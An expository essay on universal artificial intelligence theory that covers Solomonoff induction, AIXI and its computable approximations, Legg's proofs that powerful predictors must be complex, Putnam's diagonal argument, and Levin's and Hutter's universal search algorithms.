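One problem is that the mixture depends on the choice of reference machine, and the theory does not identify any machine as the natural one. On another machine, program C might need 3 bits and program A 6. After four 0s, the probability of a fifth would then be 1/9 instead of 8/9. The standard reply is that the choice matters less as data accumulate. If either machine can simulate the other with a program of 100 bits, each mixture gives every string at least 2^(−100) times the probability that the other gives it, so neither assigns zero probability to anything that has positive probability under the other. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962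 then implies that the two sets of predictions almost surely converge.

The other problem is that nobody can compute the mixture. The standard reply is that people can compute approximations, for example by ignoring programs that take too long to run.

Neth argues that one cannot appeal to both convergence and approximation. A usable approximation is a computable probability distribution, and every such distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations can have different blind spots, so one may rule out a sequence that the other allows. The convergence theorem then no longer applies, and the two might disagree forever. Relying on convergence therefore requires keeping the uncomputable ideal.

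Neth gives an example of two distributions that never converge. One models every bit as the toss of a fair coin, and the other assigns probability 1 to every bit being 0. After a million 0s, the first still assigns a probability of one half to the next bit being 0.

Neth considers two ways to avoid this problem. We could accept only approximations that share the same blind spots, but then we would be assuming more about the world than that it is computable, which Solomonoff's theory was designed to avoid. Or we could hold that our real beliefs are those of the ideal mixture, and that the approximation is only a tool for calculating them. Neth replies that, plausibly, a physical agent can have and act on only computable beliefs. He admits that it is difficult to say what gives an agent one set of beliefs rather than another.

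Hutter (2010) had conceded part of this long before, in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*. He writes that dependence on the machine "seriously hinders" applications to small problems. He calls finding a unique best machine the most important open problem in the study of algorithmic randomness, and thinks solving it needs a conceptual breakthrough.

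The dilemma is a strong objection to the claim that Solomonoff's theory gives people a usable, objective starting point, but it lends little support to ad hoc predictors, which have blind spots too. It also shows only that approximations may fail to converge. Two approximations that mix the same finite list of programs do converge, even with different weights, if every weight is above zero and one of the programs is right. A designer therefore has to decide which patterns a system should be able to learn, and needs some knowledge of the world to decide well.

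### AIXI

AIXI applies the same weighting to an agent that acts. At each step k the agent chooses an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. It aims for the highest total reward up to step m, the end of its life. Hutter defines its choice as

a_k = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (r_k + … + r_m) · Σ 2^(−|q|)

Each "max" ranges over the agent's possible actions at one step, and the "Σ" after it ranges over the percepts that might follow. The last sum covers every program q that would produce both the percepts so far and the imagined future ones in response to the agent's actions. The formula thus weights each possible future by the programs that would lead to it, with the agent assumed to choose the best action at every later step.

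Suppose there are two levers, and only two programs fit the agent's experience so far:

| Program | Weight | Left lever pays | Right lever pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| q2 | 1/8 | 1 | 2 |

With one round left, the left lever is worth 3/8 and the right lever 2/8, so AIXI pulls the left one. With ten rounds left, pulling the left lever every time is worth 10 × 3/8 = 3.75. If AIXI tries the right lever first, it learns which program is correct. It then keeps pulling the right lever and collects 20 if q2 is correct, or switches to the left lever and collects 9 if q1 is correct. This plan is worth 20/8 + 9/4 = 4.75, so AIXI tries the right lever without needing a separate rule about when to explore.

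Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. He proved that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But he noted that no error bound like the one for prediction can hold for an agent that acts. A forecaster sees the next bit whether or not its forecast was right, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If q2 had a weight of 2^(−30), AIXI would pull the left lever all ten times and get no evidence that the right one was better.

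The choice of reference machine therefore matters even more for agents than for forecasters. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that bad initial weights can permanently prevent AIXI from acting optimally in some computable environments. Researchers had conjectured that it would eventually act optimally in all of them. Extra exploration can alleviate the problem, for example through Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true.

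### How far AIXI is from being computable

In 2003 Hutter believed that a program could at least approximate AIXI's choices by making guesses that eventually settle on the right action. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that this is not true in general of the standard version, which has an infinite future and gives later rewards less weight.

Ties are one difficulty. With two rounds left in the lever example, both first moves are worth exactly 6/8. The agent can pick either, but a program that only has improving estimates of the two values can never confirm that they are equal, so its preference might keep changing forever. The solution is to accept any action whose value is within some small margin ε of the best.

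The other cause is a flaw in the definition. Some environments may end, meaning that they stop producing percepts. The original formula for an infinite future counts rewards only in futures that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. The original AIXI chooses the 0.01. Leike and Hutter replaced the formula with one that counts every reward received, and the corrected agent chooses the 1. With both changes, AIXI becomes limit computable.

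| Quantity or agent | What a program can do |
|---|---|
| Solomonoff's M(x) | Approach it from below |
| Solomonoff's predictions | Produce guesses that eventually settle |
| AIXI, original version with an infinite future | Not even that, for some reference machines |
| AIXI, corrected and within ε of the best | Produce guesses that eventually settle |
| AIXItl, the version with limits on time and length | Compute it exactly, at enormous cost |

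Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be limit computable, since otherwise it would be "useless to guide practical research". This test is lenient, because a program that computes an ideal in the limit can still be off by an unknown amount whenever one stops it, and Hutter had already written that such convergence is far too slow to be of direct use. Failing the test may not matter much either, since a builder who wants a nearly optimal action over a limited number of steps runs into neither of the two problems.

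### Versions that run

AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, chooses among all programs of at most l bits. Each program must output an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow. Before acting, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate the reward. At each step it runs every remaining program for time t and takes the action with the highest estimate.

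Running all these candidates takes time on the order of t · 2^l per step. The initial search for proofs takes even longer, because the proofs are typically much longer than the programs. AIXItl also beats only programs that have a short proof that their estimates are sound, and it discards the rest, including any that act well.

Hutter, who invented AIXI, claimed to have "reduced the AI problem to (mere) computational questions", and called this a nontrivial result but not a practical solution. He also conceded that designers should supply special-purpose algorithms from the start to save computation. He expected many of them to simplify the general system's inputs and outputs. So he accepts part of the uncomputability argument's conclusion, but he wants specialized methods inside a general design.

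He suggested that AIXI might be more useful as a source of simpler theories, as Solomonoff's theory had been for the principle of minimum description length. Under this principle, introduced by Jorma Rissanen in 1978, the best statistical model is the one that gives the shortest total description of the model and the data. Suppose that a coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses. Describing the tosses one by one takes 1,000 bits. If we first use about 10 bits to state that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, an efficient code needs only about 469 more, so a biased coin is the better model. With 510 heads, the code would save less than one bit, which is less than the bits needed to state the bias, so we should choose a fair coin.

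Minimum description length is better evidence than minimax that an uncomputable ideal can guide practice, because its ideal, Kolmogorov complexity, is uncomputable, whereas full minimax search only requires a great deal of computation. Statisticians can still compute description lengths because they compare a limited class of models instead of all programs.

The best-known attempt to build AIXI is *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, which Joel Veness, Kee Siong Ng, Marcus Hutter, William Uther and David Silver published in 2011. They replaced the two parts that make AIXI impossible to run. Their agent mixes all models of a simple kind, in which the next bit depends on at most the last D bits of the agent's history, rather than all programs. For D = 10 there are more than 10^180 such models, but context tree weighting, a technique from data compression, computes the exact mixture with about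 a dozen small updates per bit. The agent also simulates a sample of possible futures rather than examining all of them, and runs most of its simulations on actions that have done well so far.

Without being told the rules, the agent learned several small mazes, noughts and crosses, a biased version of rock-paper-scissors and a simplified three-card poker. It also learned to find food and avoid ghosts in a version of Pac-Man that showed it only part of the maze, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts when a power pill had made them vulnerable. It could not learn patterns that depended on events more than D bits back, and its designers chose D and other settings separately for each game.

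Leike and Hutter call such applications "impressive", though Hutter co-wrote both papers. The agent shows that AIXI can serve as a template, since its designers knew which two parts they needed and could look for the best practical version of each. But the parts came from data compression and computer Go, and the agent never got beyond small problems. Veness and Silver later worked on DeepMind's 2015 program that learned to play 49 Atari games from screen images. That program used a neural network to estimate the value of each action directly, without AIXI's mixture of models or its search through possible futures. It used the same design and settings for all 49 games, so it was not ad hoc either.

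### Universal AI in 2025 and 2026

Recent theory has moved towards practical reinforcement learning. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, point out that AIXI and all the other established universal agents are model-based, meaning they predict how the environment will respond. But practical reinforcement learning is mostly model-free, meaning it learns which actions bring reward without learning how the environment works.

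Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, uses a universal mixture to predict the total reward over the next H steps for each available action, based on what has followed its past actions. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability it picks one at random. Kim and Lee proved that, with suitable settings, AIQI's performance eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible. An earlier theorem shows that no agent without randomness, including AIXI, can have this guarantee for small margins.

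However, the proof requires the agent's mixture to include the correct predictor of its own rewards. Those rewards depend on the agent's behavior, which depends on the mixture. Kim and Lee satisfy the condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. So AIQI brings the theory closer in form to practical methods, but no one could build the main example in which its guarantee holds.

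Other researchers are still working on the definition of AIXI. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends it from rewards to more general goals and returns to the problem of probabilities that add up to less than one. One can interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. The paper also considers replacing the ordinary expected value with the Choquet integral, a different way of averaging that can represent ignorance about what happens next. It finds that the resulting values are slightly closer to computable.

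*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, 2026) uses the theory differently, treating universal AI as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence. The report considers four routes beyond human-level AI: scaling up existing systems, new paradigms, large groups of cooperating agents, and AI that improves itself. The theory describes the limit that such progress might approach. This is a real use for an ideal, but it is different from guiding engineers' decisions about what to build next.

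### Hutter's case for ideals, and the replies

Hutter defended this kind of theory most directly in his guest post, *Computability in Artificial Intelligence*. He listed four reasons he had heard for keeping computation at the centre of AI and answered each.

He answered the first point, that AI belongs to computer science, by saying that confining AI to one discipline doesn't help solve any real-world problem. This is fair, but it doesn't show that ignoring computation would help.

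He answered the second objection, that formalizing intelligence is useless without finding efficient programs, by saying that other fields had successfully separated the two tasks. His examples were set theory, quantum theory and minimax. He accepted that the two sides need to interact. His later work with Leike suggests that this interaction needs to be close, because he and Leike were studying AIXI's computability when they came across the mistake in how it treats environments that end.

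The third was that intelligence and computation might be inseparable. Hutter compared intelligence to prime numbers. The definition of a prime mentions no algorithm, yet mathematicians derive fast tests from it. But mathematicians can check a fast test against the definition for as many numbers as they like, whereas researchers can compare an AI system's choices with AIXI's only in toy cases where the list of possible programs is artificially short.

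The fourth objection was that AI becomes trivial if computation is unlimited, because a program could try everything. Hutter replied that this works only for well-defined problems, such as perfect play in chess. Most of AI has no agreed objective, so even an unlimited computer would have no criterion for its search. He presented AIXI as the first complete formal objective. I think this is his best answer, since it identifies specifying the objective as a task that faster hardware cannot do.

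He also claimed that each new fundamental theory of physics seems less computable than the last. When a commenter asked for evidence, he explained that he had meant "harder to compute". That makes the comparison much weaker, because a theory that is hard to compute is an example of reading (4), requiring a lot of computation, while AIXI's problem begins with reading (1).

The commenter who objected that compromises could degrade an AIXI-like agent by uncontrolled amounts also questioned the assumption that AIXI's environment is computable. If the reason for it is that we can only build computable agents, the commenter argued, it is inconsistent to care about computable worlds but not about how much computation is needed. Hutter replied that this was not his reason, and that physics strongly suggests that the real world is computable. The commenter also credited AIXI with addressing generalization,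 and said that many simpler methods with proofs, including some of the commenter's own, were closer to memorization.

Hutter's analogy with chess programs answers the objection about uncontrolled errors better than it may seem, because minimax did more than inspire chess programmers. Suppose a program has found a move that guarantees at least a draw, and then finds that the opponent can answer a second move by winning a rook and the game. The program can ignore the opponent's other answers to the second move, since that move is already worse than the first. This shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, can save an enormous amount of work. It also gives the same result as a full minimax search to the same depth, which programmers could not have proved without the minimax ideal.

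But the two cases differ in two important ways. Minimax can be computed exactly for small games and for chess endings with few pieces, so programmers can test their approximations against perfect play. And in the middle of a game, much of a chess program's strength comes from its method of judging the positions where its search stops, which minimax does not supply. Hutter himself had written in 2003 that a brute-force minimax player with a reasonable amount of time plays very poorly. The history of computer chess therefore supports combining a general framework with a good deal of specific knowledge.

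The commenter who later recommended competing with a realistic set of strategies granted that approximating an ideal had been useful, but doubted that it was the best approach. The commenter added that people who choose a realistic set reason about it without referring to the larger ideal.

Suppose one of 1,000 weather forecasters is always right about whether it will rain, but we don't know which one. Each day we follow the majority of those who have never been wrong. Whenever we make a mistake, at least half of the remaining forecasters drop out, so we can make at most nine mistakes. We can show this without Solomonoff's theory. If no forecaster is perfect, we can reduce the weight of those who make mistakes instead of dropping them, and similar guarantees hold.

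This is the most serious objection in the exchange, because it relies on a guarantee that a real computer can achieve. But the proof is essentially the same as the one for Solomonoff's mixture, with 1,000 forecasters in place of all programs. The agent that Veness and his colleagues built uses the same approach, computing an exact mixture over a limited class of models. The objection shows that builders can do without the uncomputable ideal, but not that they can do without general theory, since the method works for any list of forecasters, whether they predict rain or share prices.

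## Legg's proof that powerful predictors must be complex

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, but a program might still learn all the reasonably simple ones. In 2006, Legg proved that a program that learns every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself have at least roughly that complexity. He concluded that building very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". This is the strongest formal support for the argument from uncomputability, although Legg did not recommend ad hoc methods.

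Legg allows the predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and any finite number of mistakes before they settle on the right predictions. The limits he found therefore do not depend on how fast computers are.

### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

Legg's proofs rely on the sequence that always does the opposite of what a predictor expects. Take a predictor that guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie:

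| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1 |
| 10101 | 1 | 0 |
| 101010 | 0 | 1 |

The predictor is wrong every time, even though a child could continue the pattern. We could add a rule that if there are at least two bits so far and they strictly alternate, the predictor expects the alternation to continue. The predictor then learns this sequence, but its new opposite sequence begins 1001101010 and alternates from the fifth bit onwards. Another rule could deal with that sequence, but the predictor would then have a third opposite.

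A program that generates the opposite sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for running it and flipping its answers. The sequence is therefore at most c bits more complex than the predictor, where c is a constant. Making the predictor guess at random does not help much, because the program can choose whichever bit the predictor is less likely to guess. The predictor then does no better than a coin toss.

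*Antipredictable Sequences* (1998) had already made a similar point, using a simple neural network as its example. It adds that if a predictor beats chance on one sequence, it does worse than chance by the same margin on some other sequence that is no more complicated. Good performance therefore depends on assumptions, usually unstated, about which problems will come up.

### Putnam's argument against Carnap

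The construction goes back to Hilary Putnam's 1963 criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Carnap wanted a formula for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam argued that scientists would eventually notice any computable pattern, so a formula meant to capture their reasoning should too. After enough confirming cases, the probability it gives to the next case fitting the pattern should rise above one half and stay there. He also required a way to compute how many more confirming cases would be enough to pass one half.

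Putnam proved that no formula can meet both conditions. He presented the formula with 0s until it gave another 0 a probability above one half, then presented a 1, and kept repeating these steps. By the second condition, a program can compute the length of each run of 0s, so the whole sequence is a computable pattern. Yet the formula mispredicts every 1 in it.

Carnap replied that his published systems ignored the order of observations. If order mattered, he would consider only laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of those just before it. This excludes Putnam's example, a law that the prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap thought that no physicist would take such a law seriously. His restriction is reasonable, and the agent that Veness and his colleagues built relies on the same kind of limit, but a method that accepts it is no longer universal.

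Putnam thought scientists had a better method, which was to accept the first proposed hypothesis that fits all the data and keep it until it fails. This method finds any true computable hypothesis as long as somebody proposes it. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, objects that the method depends on an outside source of hypotheses. No program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else, so a source that proposed them all would have to be uncomputable. If the source is itself a program, the method and the source together form a computable predictor, which has its own opposite sequence. Sterkenburg adds that a method that weights hypotheses by probability would do just as well with the same source.

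Sterkenburg does not discuss engineering, but his objection also applies to ad hoc methods. Engineers who write a new program for each task are an outside source of hypotheses. Their ideas may be excellent, but the engineers could also give those ideas to a general learning program.

### Whether Solomonoff's theory escapes

Solomonoff's mixture of all programs learns every computable pattern, so it meets Putnam's first condition. Sterkenburg uses an analogy with functions on whole numbers to explain how the mixture avoids the diagonal argument. Suppose a program could list every function that some program can compute for all inputs, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. We could then compute g(x) = fₓ(x) + 1, which differs from every function on the list, so the list cannot be complete. But if the list also includes programs that may run forever, there is no contradiction, because g is on the list and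 computing it never finishes on the input equal to its own position.

Levin's precise version of Solomonoff's theory uses the same idea. It includes probabilities that a program can approach from below but never reach, and the mixture belongs to this larger class.

However, a prediction is one of these probabilities divided by another, and Sterkenburg uses Putnam's construction to show that no program can approach the predictions from below. If one could, a second program could use it to output 0s until the estimated probability of another 0 passed one half. Since the estimate could only rise, the true prediction would be above one half too. The second program could then output a 1 and repeat the process forever, generating a computable sequence that Solomonoff's method never learns, which is impossible.

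The predictions are still limit computable, but the diagonal argument works again at that level, because every limit computable predictor has a limit computable opposite. The same happens at each higher level of uncomputability. Sterkenburg concludes that "Putnam's argument stands".

In his more recent *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) also questions whether the ideal can guide designers. He points out that for any computable predictor, one can choose a reference machine and limits on computation that make it count as an approximation to Solomonoff's, so the advice to approximate the ideal rules out no computable predictor. He thinks designers would do better to examine what their methods assume about the data, since every computable method must assume something. This is a good reason not to rely on the ideal alone, but it does not favour ad hoc methods, because an assumption such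 as "recent observations matter more than old ones" can be useful in many tasks.

### Why the predictor must be complex

A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence that starts with a million random bits and then continues with 0s forever. Legg's Theorem 4.3 is about predictors that learn every sequence up to some level of complexity, n. The proof is short:

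1. Suppose that a predictor p learns every sequence of complexity n or less.
2. Build the opposite sequence of p. Since p is wrong about every bit of it, p does not learn it.
3. The opposite sequence must therefore have a complexity above n.
4. But its complexity is at most that of p plus c bits.
5. So p has a complexity above n − c.

If c were 200 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence of up to 10,000 bits would itself need more than 9,800 bits.

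Legg also shows that a predictor need not be much more complex than this. His example contains a number, h, the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever. To predict the next bit after k bits, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then predicts bit k + 1 of the first of these, in a fixed order, whose first k bits match the data. A program that later stops printing can cause wrong predictions at first, but once k is large enough, only the h endless programs print k + 1 bits. The data eventually rule out those that differ from the true sequence.

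This predictor is a short general procedure with one very informative number, h. Writing down h takes about n bits, and everything else in the predictor except n has a fixed length. So a predictor can be complex in Legg's sense without being a large collection of special tricks.

A single sequence can also require a complex predictor. A program could always follow whichever predictor shorter than n bits has made the fewest mistakes so far. In the sequence where each bit is the opposite of what this program predicts, the predictor it follows is always wrong. If one of the short predictors stopped making mistakes, the others would accumulate them until that predictor had the fewest. Once the program followed it, that predictor would be wrong again. So no predictor shorter than n bits can learn the sequence. Legg comments that a predictor that does learn it must contain information that nobody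 could get just by observing the sequence.

### Predictors that nobody can prove powerful

Legg's first reason for expecting experiments to replace theory is that very complex programs are hard to analyse. His Theorem 7.1 sets a stronger limit on proving that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to a given level of complexity. For any consistent set of axioms that can express such claims, there is a level beyond which no such claim can be proved from those axioms, even though predictors that powerful exist.

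Suppose a program searches through all proofs in order until it finds one showing that some predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, then prints that predictor. The program needs a fixed number of bits for the axioms and the search procedure, plus a few more to specify n (about 30 are enough for n = 1,000,000). If such a proof existed, this short program would print the predictor, so the predictor's complexity would be low. But a predictor that learns all these sequences must have a complexity of about n or more. For large n this is a contradiction, so the search can never succeed.

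If the fixed part of the search program took 800 bits and c were 100, the contradiction would start at about n = 920. Legg estimates that the threshold is on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and reference machine. A thousand bits is 125 bytes, enough to store about 125 letters of text.

He extends both results to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

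The theorem concerns the claim that a predictor learns every sequence up to a high level of complexity. Researchers can still prove many useful results, such as that a method learns every sequence in a narrower class or does nearly as well as the best forecaster on a list. Legg proves a result of this kind, and it weakens the case for abandoning general methods.

### The hard sequences take too long to compute

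Legg's Lemma 6.2 describes one short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. Given n bits, it runs every program of at most n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It keeps those that reproduce the data and print at least one more bit, then predicts the next bit using the first of them in a fixed order. Once n is large enough, the programs it keeps always include one that generates the true sequence. The predictor drops any program earlier in the order once that program disagrees with the data, so it eventually stops making mistakes.

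This predictor has an opposite sequence too, but generating it requires running the predictor, which takes far more than 2ⁿ steps, so the sequence falls outside the class that the predictor learns. Legg concludes that sequences that only complex predictors can learn are practically impossible to compute. The conclusion also holds for faster-growing limits than 2ⁿ, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard compares the limit with Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most 10^120 elementary operations. For n above 400, 2ⁿ is larger than this, so Hibbard thinks it reasonable to call Legg's short predictor an elegant universal predictor for the physical world. If he is right, the sequences behind Legg's theorem are no reason to give up on a simple general method, because no physical process could generate the ones this predictor misses.

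But Hibbard points out that nobody can run this predictor either. To predict one bit from 200 bits of data, it would have to run about 2^201 programs for 2^201 steps each, or roughly 10^121 steps in total. That is more than Lloyd's estimate for the whole history of the universe.

The original difficulty also returns if we limit the computing time of both the predictors and the programs that generate the sequences. Flipping a bit takes almost no time, so generating the opposite of each prediction takes hardly any longer than running the predictor. If a predictor takes up a megabyte and spends one second on each bit, a program of about the same size and speed can generate a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. Legg notes that a version of his theorem therefore holds for measures of complexity that include time or memory. He thinks we should restrict both the sequences and the predictors,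 and perhaps study how quickly predictors learn, but warns that this is much harder to analyse.

Hibbard studied a version in which an opponent sees the predictor's past guesses and tries not to match them. He proved that either side can eventually win every round if it has enough computing power to simulate all the opponents it might face. He also ran experiments with two simple programs that recorded each other's behavior in tables. A program's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a broad range of settings, one program eventually took all the computing resources and kept them, although more frequent random choices could prevent this.

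*Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) develops Hibbard's related proposal for measuring a predictor's intelligence, in which a predictor scores higher if it can learn to predict opponents whose running times grow faster. Researchers can then compare predictors by how much they can learn, even though none of them can learn everything.

The practical importance of the time-limited theorem depends on where the sequences come from. Poker players and spammers have a reason to work out what a program expects and do the opposite, whereas the weather does not respond to forecasts. But the sequence that does the opposite of what a crude predictor expects can be as ordinary as 1010101, so a forecaster needs good assumptions even without opponents.

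### From experimental to ad hoc

Legg's conclusion that the work must become experimental is weaker than the claim that it should be ad hoc. Suppose an engineer tests one forecasting program on electricity demand, river levels and hospital admissions, and keeps only the changes that improve its average performance on all three. The engineer relies on experiments, but the program is not ad hoc, because its success on each task is evidence that it will work on others. Legg's examples of powerful general predictors include context tree weighting and the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which predicts by finding repeated phrases. Both have limits, but neither was built for a single task.

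Writing separate programs does not avoid the theorem either. A collection of 50 predictors, with a rule for choosing between them, is one predictor, so to learn every sequence up to complexity n, it would need a complexity of about n or more, like any other predictor.

Specialized methods do have one advantage here, which is that they can be simpler. Somebody who only wants to predict tides can use a short program based on the positions of the Moon and Sun, without the complexity that a very general predictor requires. The theorem is a good reason to doubt that a single short program will do everything well, but a much weaker reason to build 50 programs when one longer program could handle all 50 tasks.

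### Complexity from training data

The theorem also doesn't require people to write the complexity by hand. In *The crux of the problem*, a post to a mailing list on general AI, Mahoney (2006) argued that building a language model of the necessary size by hand would be hopeless. He thought that people's desire for simple theories, encouraged by early successes with toy systems, was leading them into a dead end. His argument applies equally to short theories and to writing the rules one by one.

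Legg does not discuss where a predictor's complexity should come from, so the rest of this argument is not his. Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information a program contains, whatever its source. If a learning program turns a set of data into a trained predictor, then

K(trained predictor) ≤ K(learning program) + K(training data) + a constant.

If the learning program makes random choices, these count as part of the data. Suppose people write a learning program of 100,000 bits and train it on a billion bits of weather records. The trained predictor could have a complexity of nearly a billion bits, even though its designers wrote only a ten-thousandth of that. An engineer who writes 50 lines of 40 characters a day produces at most 16,000 bits a day. At 250 working days a year, writing a billion bits would take 250 years.

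The formula also limits what training can do, because a trained predictor cannot contain more information than the learning program and its training data combined. A billion digits of pi would add almost nothing, since a short program can print them. A billion coin tosses could add a billion bits but would be useless for predicting anything else, so a predictor can be as complex as the theorem requires without being good.

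The predictor also cannot get the missing information from the sequence it is predicting, because Legg's theorem holds no matter how much of that sequence the predictor sees. The information must come from another source, such as records of other sequences or the knowledge of engineers.

Neither writing rules by hand nor training a general program can give a team certainty that its predictor meets Legg's strictest standard. His example of a predictor that learns every sequence up to complexity n needs the number h. If somebody could prove the value of h for an n well above the threshold, they could also prove what the predictor learns, which Theorem 7.1 rules out. Under either approach, a team has to settle for a predictor that works on many of the sequences people care about, and test it to find out how many.

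## Universal search, a computable general method that is too slow

Legg's limits apply to predictors, which have to commit to a guess before anyone can see whether it is right. Many other problems let a solver check an answer before committing to it. For example, a solver can check a proposed factor of a large number with one division, or a proposed school timetable by counting the clashes. In 1973 Leonid Levin announced a computable procedure, now called universal search or Levin search, that solves every such problem that has a solution. The premise that no universal solution is computable is therefore false for this class of problems.

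### Levin's procedure

Levin's paper was only two pages long. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, says that the version people usually describe "may be" the one Levin meant. It works as follows:

1. Give every possible program a share of the computing time. A program of l bits gets a share of 2^(−l), so each extra bit halves the share. (No program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total at or below 1.)
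2. Run all the programs in parallel.
3. Whenever a program prints an answer, check it. Stop if the answer is right, and otherwise carry on with the other programs.

Suppose that we want a factor of 8,051 and that only four programs exist:

| Program | Length | Share of time | Steps needed, including the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: loop forever | 1 bit | 1/2 | never answers |
| B: always answer 2 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 2, but the answer is wrong |
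| C: try 2, 3, 4 and so on | 3 bits | 1/8 | 82 |
| D: add 1, 4, 9 and so on to the number until the total is a square | 4 bits | 1/16 | 10 |

Program D finds that 8,051 + 49 = 8,100, which is 90², so 8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97. D gets one sixteenth of the time, so it finishes its 10 steps after 160 steps in total, while C would have needed 656. D is one bit longer than C, which halves its share of the time, but it is about eight times as fast.

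Program A wastes half the time but does no other harm. The halting problem does not arise, because the search only has to check whether an answer is right, not whether a program will stop.

### The time bound

If a program of l bits would find and check an answer in t steps, it needs t / 2^(−l) steps of the whole search. The search therefore takes at most

2^l · t

steps. This holds for every program that solves the problem, including the best one, even if nobody has ever thought of it.

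A real computer cannot run infinitely many programs at once. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, analyses a version that works in rounds. In a round with a budget of T steps, it runs each program of at most log₂ T bits for T · 2^(−l) steps, where l is the program's length in bits. It then doubles T and starts again. All the earlier rounds together take less time than the last one, so working in rounds roughly doubles the time. The bound can double again if the best program narrowly fails to finish in the previous round.

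The factor 2^l does not depend on the size of the problem. If the best timetabling program takes n² steps for n classes, universal search takes at most 2^l · n². Nobody knows whether any program can solve all problems with quickly checkable answers in a time that grows only as a fixed power of their size. If one can, so can universal search, at least on problems that have a solution.

But the factor is enormous for all but the shortest programs. The following times are for a solver that needs 1,000 steps, on a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second, which is roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers:

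| Length of the solver | Time for universal search |
|---|---|
| 40 bits | about a thousandth of a second |
| 60 bits | about 20 minutes |
| 80 bits | about 38 years |
| 100 bits | about 40 million years |

A hundred bits can store about twelve letters of text. A machine a thousand times faster would allow programs only ten bits longer in the same time. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, puts the typical slowdown at far more than 10^1000, and a program of about 415 characters is enough to cause a slowdown of that size.

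### What this does to the premise

Under reading (2), no computable method succeeds on every computable problem. The opposite-sequence proof behind that reading doesn't work for universal search, because the search loses only time on a wrong answer before discarding it and continuing.

Universal search runs forever when no solution exists, so it only semi-decides whether there is one. Many practical problems, such as school timetabling, have finitely many candidate solutions, so a second process can try them all and report failure if none works. Trying every candidate is already a computable general method for these problems, so Levin's contribution was to show that a general method can match the speed of the best specialized one, up to a constant factor.

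This constant factor also applies to ad hoc methods, because the programs that universal search runs include every solver an engineer will ever write for a checkable problem. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) uses the same idea to compare two versions of the search. A crude version gives the first program every second step, the second program every second remaining step, and so on. It is at most a constant factor slower than a more refined version, because the refined version is one of the programs on its list.

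In practice, the engineer's approach is still far faster. Somebody who knows how timetables work can write a 1,000-character solver in an afternoon. That solver has 8,000 bits, so universal search could take 10^2408 times as long as the solver does.

Universal search also needs a quick way to check candidate solutions, which many AI tasks lack. Schmidhuber points out that if an agent's task is to maximize its reward over its lifetime, testing a single way of behaving could take the whole lifetime.

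### Hutter's algorithm

Hutter replaced the check with a proof. His algorithm takes any problem with an exact definition and divides the computing time between three processes:

- The first gets 10% and lists all proofs in a formal system. It picks out those showing that some program p always gives the right answer, and does so within a stated time limit t_p(x) for each input x.
- The second gets 10% and calculates these time limits for the input at hand.
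- The third gets 80% and runs the program with the lowest limit found so far, for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. It changes to a better program when the other two processes find one.

For every program p that has such a proof, the total time is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d · (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on the input. Hutter could reduce the 5 to just above 4, but no further. (Schmidhuber's accounts give a factor just above 1.)

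Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method whose time grows only as n^2.81. Nobody knew whether another method might need only about n² · log n steps. If such a method exists, and its correctness and speed can be proved, then Hutter's algorithm takes at most about five times as long on large enough matrices, even though nobody has discovered the method.

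Such matrices would have to be unimaginably large because the constant c is more than 40 · 2^(L+1), where L is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of only 1,000 bits, this is over 10^302 steps, while Lloyd's estimate for the history of the universe was 10^120. Hutter calls his bounds for the constants "tremendous". He presents the work partly as a warning against ignoring constants, since by the usual conventions even 10^42 counts as a constant.

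Chedid rewrote universal search to look through proofs and claimed that this avoided the large additive constant. But the constant remains, because his calculation assumes that the search stops within the time limit of the program it finds. This is possible only when the input is so large that running the program takes longer than finding the proof.

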